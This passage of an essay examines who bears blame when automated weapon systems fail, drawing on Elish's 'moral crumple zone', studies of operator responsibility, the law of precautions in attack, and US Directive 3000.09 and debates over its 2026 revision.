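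### Who absorbs the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One case in Elish's 2019 paper is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly by hand. Elish thinks public accounts of both accidents put too much weight on the operators' errors and too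 little on the systems that made those errors more likely.

She argues that automation takes over most of the work, but the organisation still gives someone the formal duty to supervise it. When the system fails, that duty makes the supervisor the obvious person to blame, even if nobody could have performed it in the time available. Her cases show that this happens, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often.

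In the survey *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame* found a different pattern in three studies with 628 participants, which included military scenarios. People blamed whichever party, human or machine, had broken a rule or norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

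The two results are compatible if people think a driver who fails to take over has broken a rule, since drivers of such cars are supposed to watch the road. If so, an organisation can direct blame towards operators simply by giving them a duty they can't fulfil.

Operators may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants watched for ten seconds and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Software left six, four, two or one of the actions available. The available actions always included a correct one in the first nine emergencies, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

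Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others. They also felt that they had understood less and done less to cause it. There was no significant difference between those with two, four and six actions, so Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, provided a meaningful choice remains.

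The last emergency makes that result less reassuring. People who had several actions available felt more responsible for the crash than those who had only one, although no one could have prevented it, even with six. An officer with both an "approve" and a "reject" button may likewise feel more responsible for a shootdown, even if there was no time to find out which was right. The study also gives little evidence that more choice made people better supervisors, because they chose correctly more often only when the software left them a single action.

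Official punishments don't follow Elish's pattern consistently. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy punished nobody. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten people over Flight 752 and gave the launcher's commander the longest term, ten years. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the Hornet case, and the Gettysburg investigation faulted the ship's captain. Politics and military custom probably explain these differences as much as the amount of control each person had.

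### What a commander answers for

The usual reply to Elish is that the operator is not the only person in control. Somebody decided to put the system in automatic mode, and chose where, for how long and with what settings. That person may have had hours to think, and can fairly be held responsible for the result even if the operator had only three seconds.

Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility doesn't separately count control exercised in advance. It divides the outcome between the operator and the machine, so everything an officer decided beforehand counts as part of the machine's share. Suppose an officer lets a ship's system fire automatically in a sector where jets return to the carrier, and the system shoots one down. The measure assigns the operator almost no responsibility, which seems right, but it doesn't show the officer's responsibility.

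The reply is persuasive when the commander understood the risk. It is weaker when the commander could not have known about the risk, as with Patriot's tables of settings, which few soldiers understood. A commander can also become a crumple zone. The Gettysburg's captain chose to fire, but much of the information he needed never reached him. If the designers, testers, trainers and commander each made one small mistake, there may also be no one who deserves much of the blame.

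International law partly supports the focus on earlier decisions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

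An operator with ten seconds to respond can't feasibly call an airport, but an officer who set up automatic engagement that morning could have. The speed of an incoming attack therefore excuses the operator from some checks, but not the officer. Lawyers can still disagree about whether the officer "decided upon" each automatic attack that followed or only the conditions for it.

These duties protect civilians, so they would apply to an airliner but not to the Tornado or the Hornet. Rules of engagement and military discipline cover attacks on one's own side. Jamming is usually not an "attack" in the legal sense because it involves no violence. It might be one if it foreseeably caused an airliner to crash.

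A state may have to pay for a mistake even if the mistake was legal. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. Criminal law is harder to apply, because war crimes generally require more than an honest mistake. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but that rule doesn't apply if no subordinate committed a crime.

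Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts has been drafting possible elements of an agreement, and its mandate runs until the convention's review conference in late 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text. Many countries want rules that require meaningful human control, but a treaty that used the phrase without specifying how much time or information a supervisor must have would not solve the problem of the three-second veto.

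### What US policy requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over these weapons, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A person could exercise judgment at the console, or earlier, by choosing where and when to switch the system on.

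U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A system with such a mode counts as autonomous even if its crew normally uses another one, so Patriot's automatic mode is enough for it to fit the definition. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

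Several kinds of system don't need the senior review. Two of the exemptions matter most here:

| Exempt system | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised local defence | An operator can intervene; the targets are equipment; the system defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | A ship's gun firing at a missile |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The targets are equipment; use follows the department's policy on non-lethal weapons | Possibly an automatic jammer acting on a radar |

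The 2012 version of the directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of the second exemption. The 2023 version dropped the example but kept the category. An automatic jammer that only disrupts a missile's radar seems to fit. It is less clear whether a jammer that also cuts off a friendly helicopter's radio would qualify, since that could indirectly get people killed.

An exempt system must still meet the rest of the directive. It must pass realistic tests and a legal review, and its operators must have suitable training. Its display must clearly show the system's status and which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine. Such a rule, if enforced, would have addressed some of the hidden rules and confusing modes in Patriot. The directive's duty of care covers those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it, which agrees with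 the reply to Elish.

The exemption for local defence depends on what a system is meant to shoot at. A new system that mislabels crewed aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003, could be exempt from senior review because its intended targets are missiles. Testing would then have to reveal the weakness, as Patriot's tests did, and someone would have to fix it in time.

The supervision condition is also hard to apply. An operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive doesn't set a minimum time. Under a strict reading, a gun that fires and hits within a quarter of a second is not supervised at all. The Navy could answer that the operator can stop the second burst. That is real control if the first burst missed, but it does little to limit the damage if the first burst hit an airliner.

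When the directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It is better understood as a set of conditions and approvals than as a ban on machines that fire by themselves.

### A revision under way

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the 2023 wording is still the safest guide to the policy.

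Proposals for the update differ over how much needs to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the missile or drone that strikes them. That would help with the accidents described here, most of which began with a wrong label rather than a faulty missile. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

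The directive's 2023 text requires tests of weapons that contain AI, including a test of whether their software can be quickly reprogrammed, though it leaves the detailed methods to others. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in saying that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved provisions in the debate over the 2027 defence bill. Both houses have to pass the same bill and the president has to sign it before the provisions become law, so the final rules remain uncertain.

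The same article describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use". If it succeeds, the limits on fully autonomous weapons will depend more on the law and on directives like this one.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons with a memo meant to reform the department's long approval processes (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could get useful defences to crews sooner, but it could also leave less time to test how those defences respond to friendly aircraft.

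### Is human review a handicap?

The military argument for less human review is that an opponent won't wait for it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal problems.

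A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI systems "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim can be true only if "AI" excludes older automation, because the Phalanx gun has been able to select and fire at targets by itself for decades. The statement also leaves out what the human in the loop has time to do.

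The argument from speed is strongest for a ship whose crew has almost no time to decide and might die waiting for a check that nobody could perform. It is much weaker for choosing targets on land hours ahead, when a few minutes of checking may do little harm. Evidence that a ship's gun must fire automatically is therefore poor evidence that targeting in general should be automatic.

Supporters of human review can accept all of this and still object to removing it wherever speed is useful. Their case depends on the reviewer having enough time, some information the machine lacks, and the authority to say no. Without these, the reviewer is mainly there to take the blame. Supporters and many opponents agree that a token approval step is useless, but supporters would improve it and opponents would drop it.

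Which response is better depends partly on what kind of aircraft might be shot down by mistake. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 launches, 20 of them at friendly or civilian aircraft, and reviewers catch half of those mistakes. The delay from review lets one extra missile through in every 200 real attacks, and each hit kills 37 people, as on the Stark. Review then saves 10 aircraft, but about 180 more people die on the ships. The aircraft saved would hold at most 20 people if they are two-seat fighters, but 1,500 if they are airliners carrying 150 people each.

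These numbers are invented, and counting lives leaves out a lot, such as the risk that shooting down an airliner starts a war. But the numbers show why a single rule for every situation would be a mistake. Review is much easier to justify near a busy airport than in a battle far from civilian traffic, and making it faster or more accurate strengthens the case for it everywhere.

A navy could measure how well its crews review the system's labels by running simulated raids in which some labels are wrong. If a crew catches almost none of the errors, and better information doesn't help, the navy should treat the system as automatic, whatever its mode is called, and decide before each watch which officer will be responsible for switching it on.
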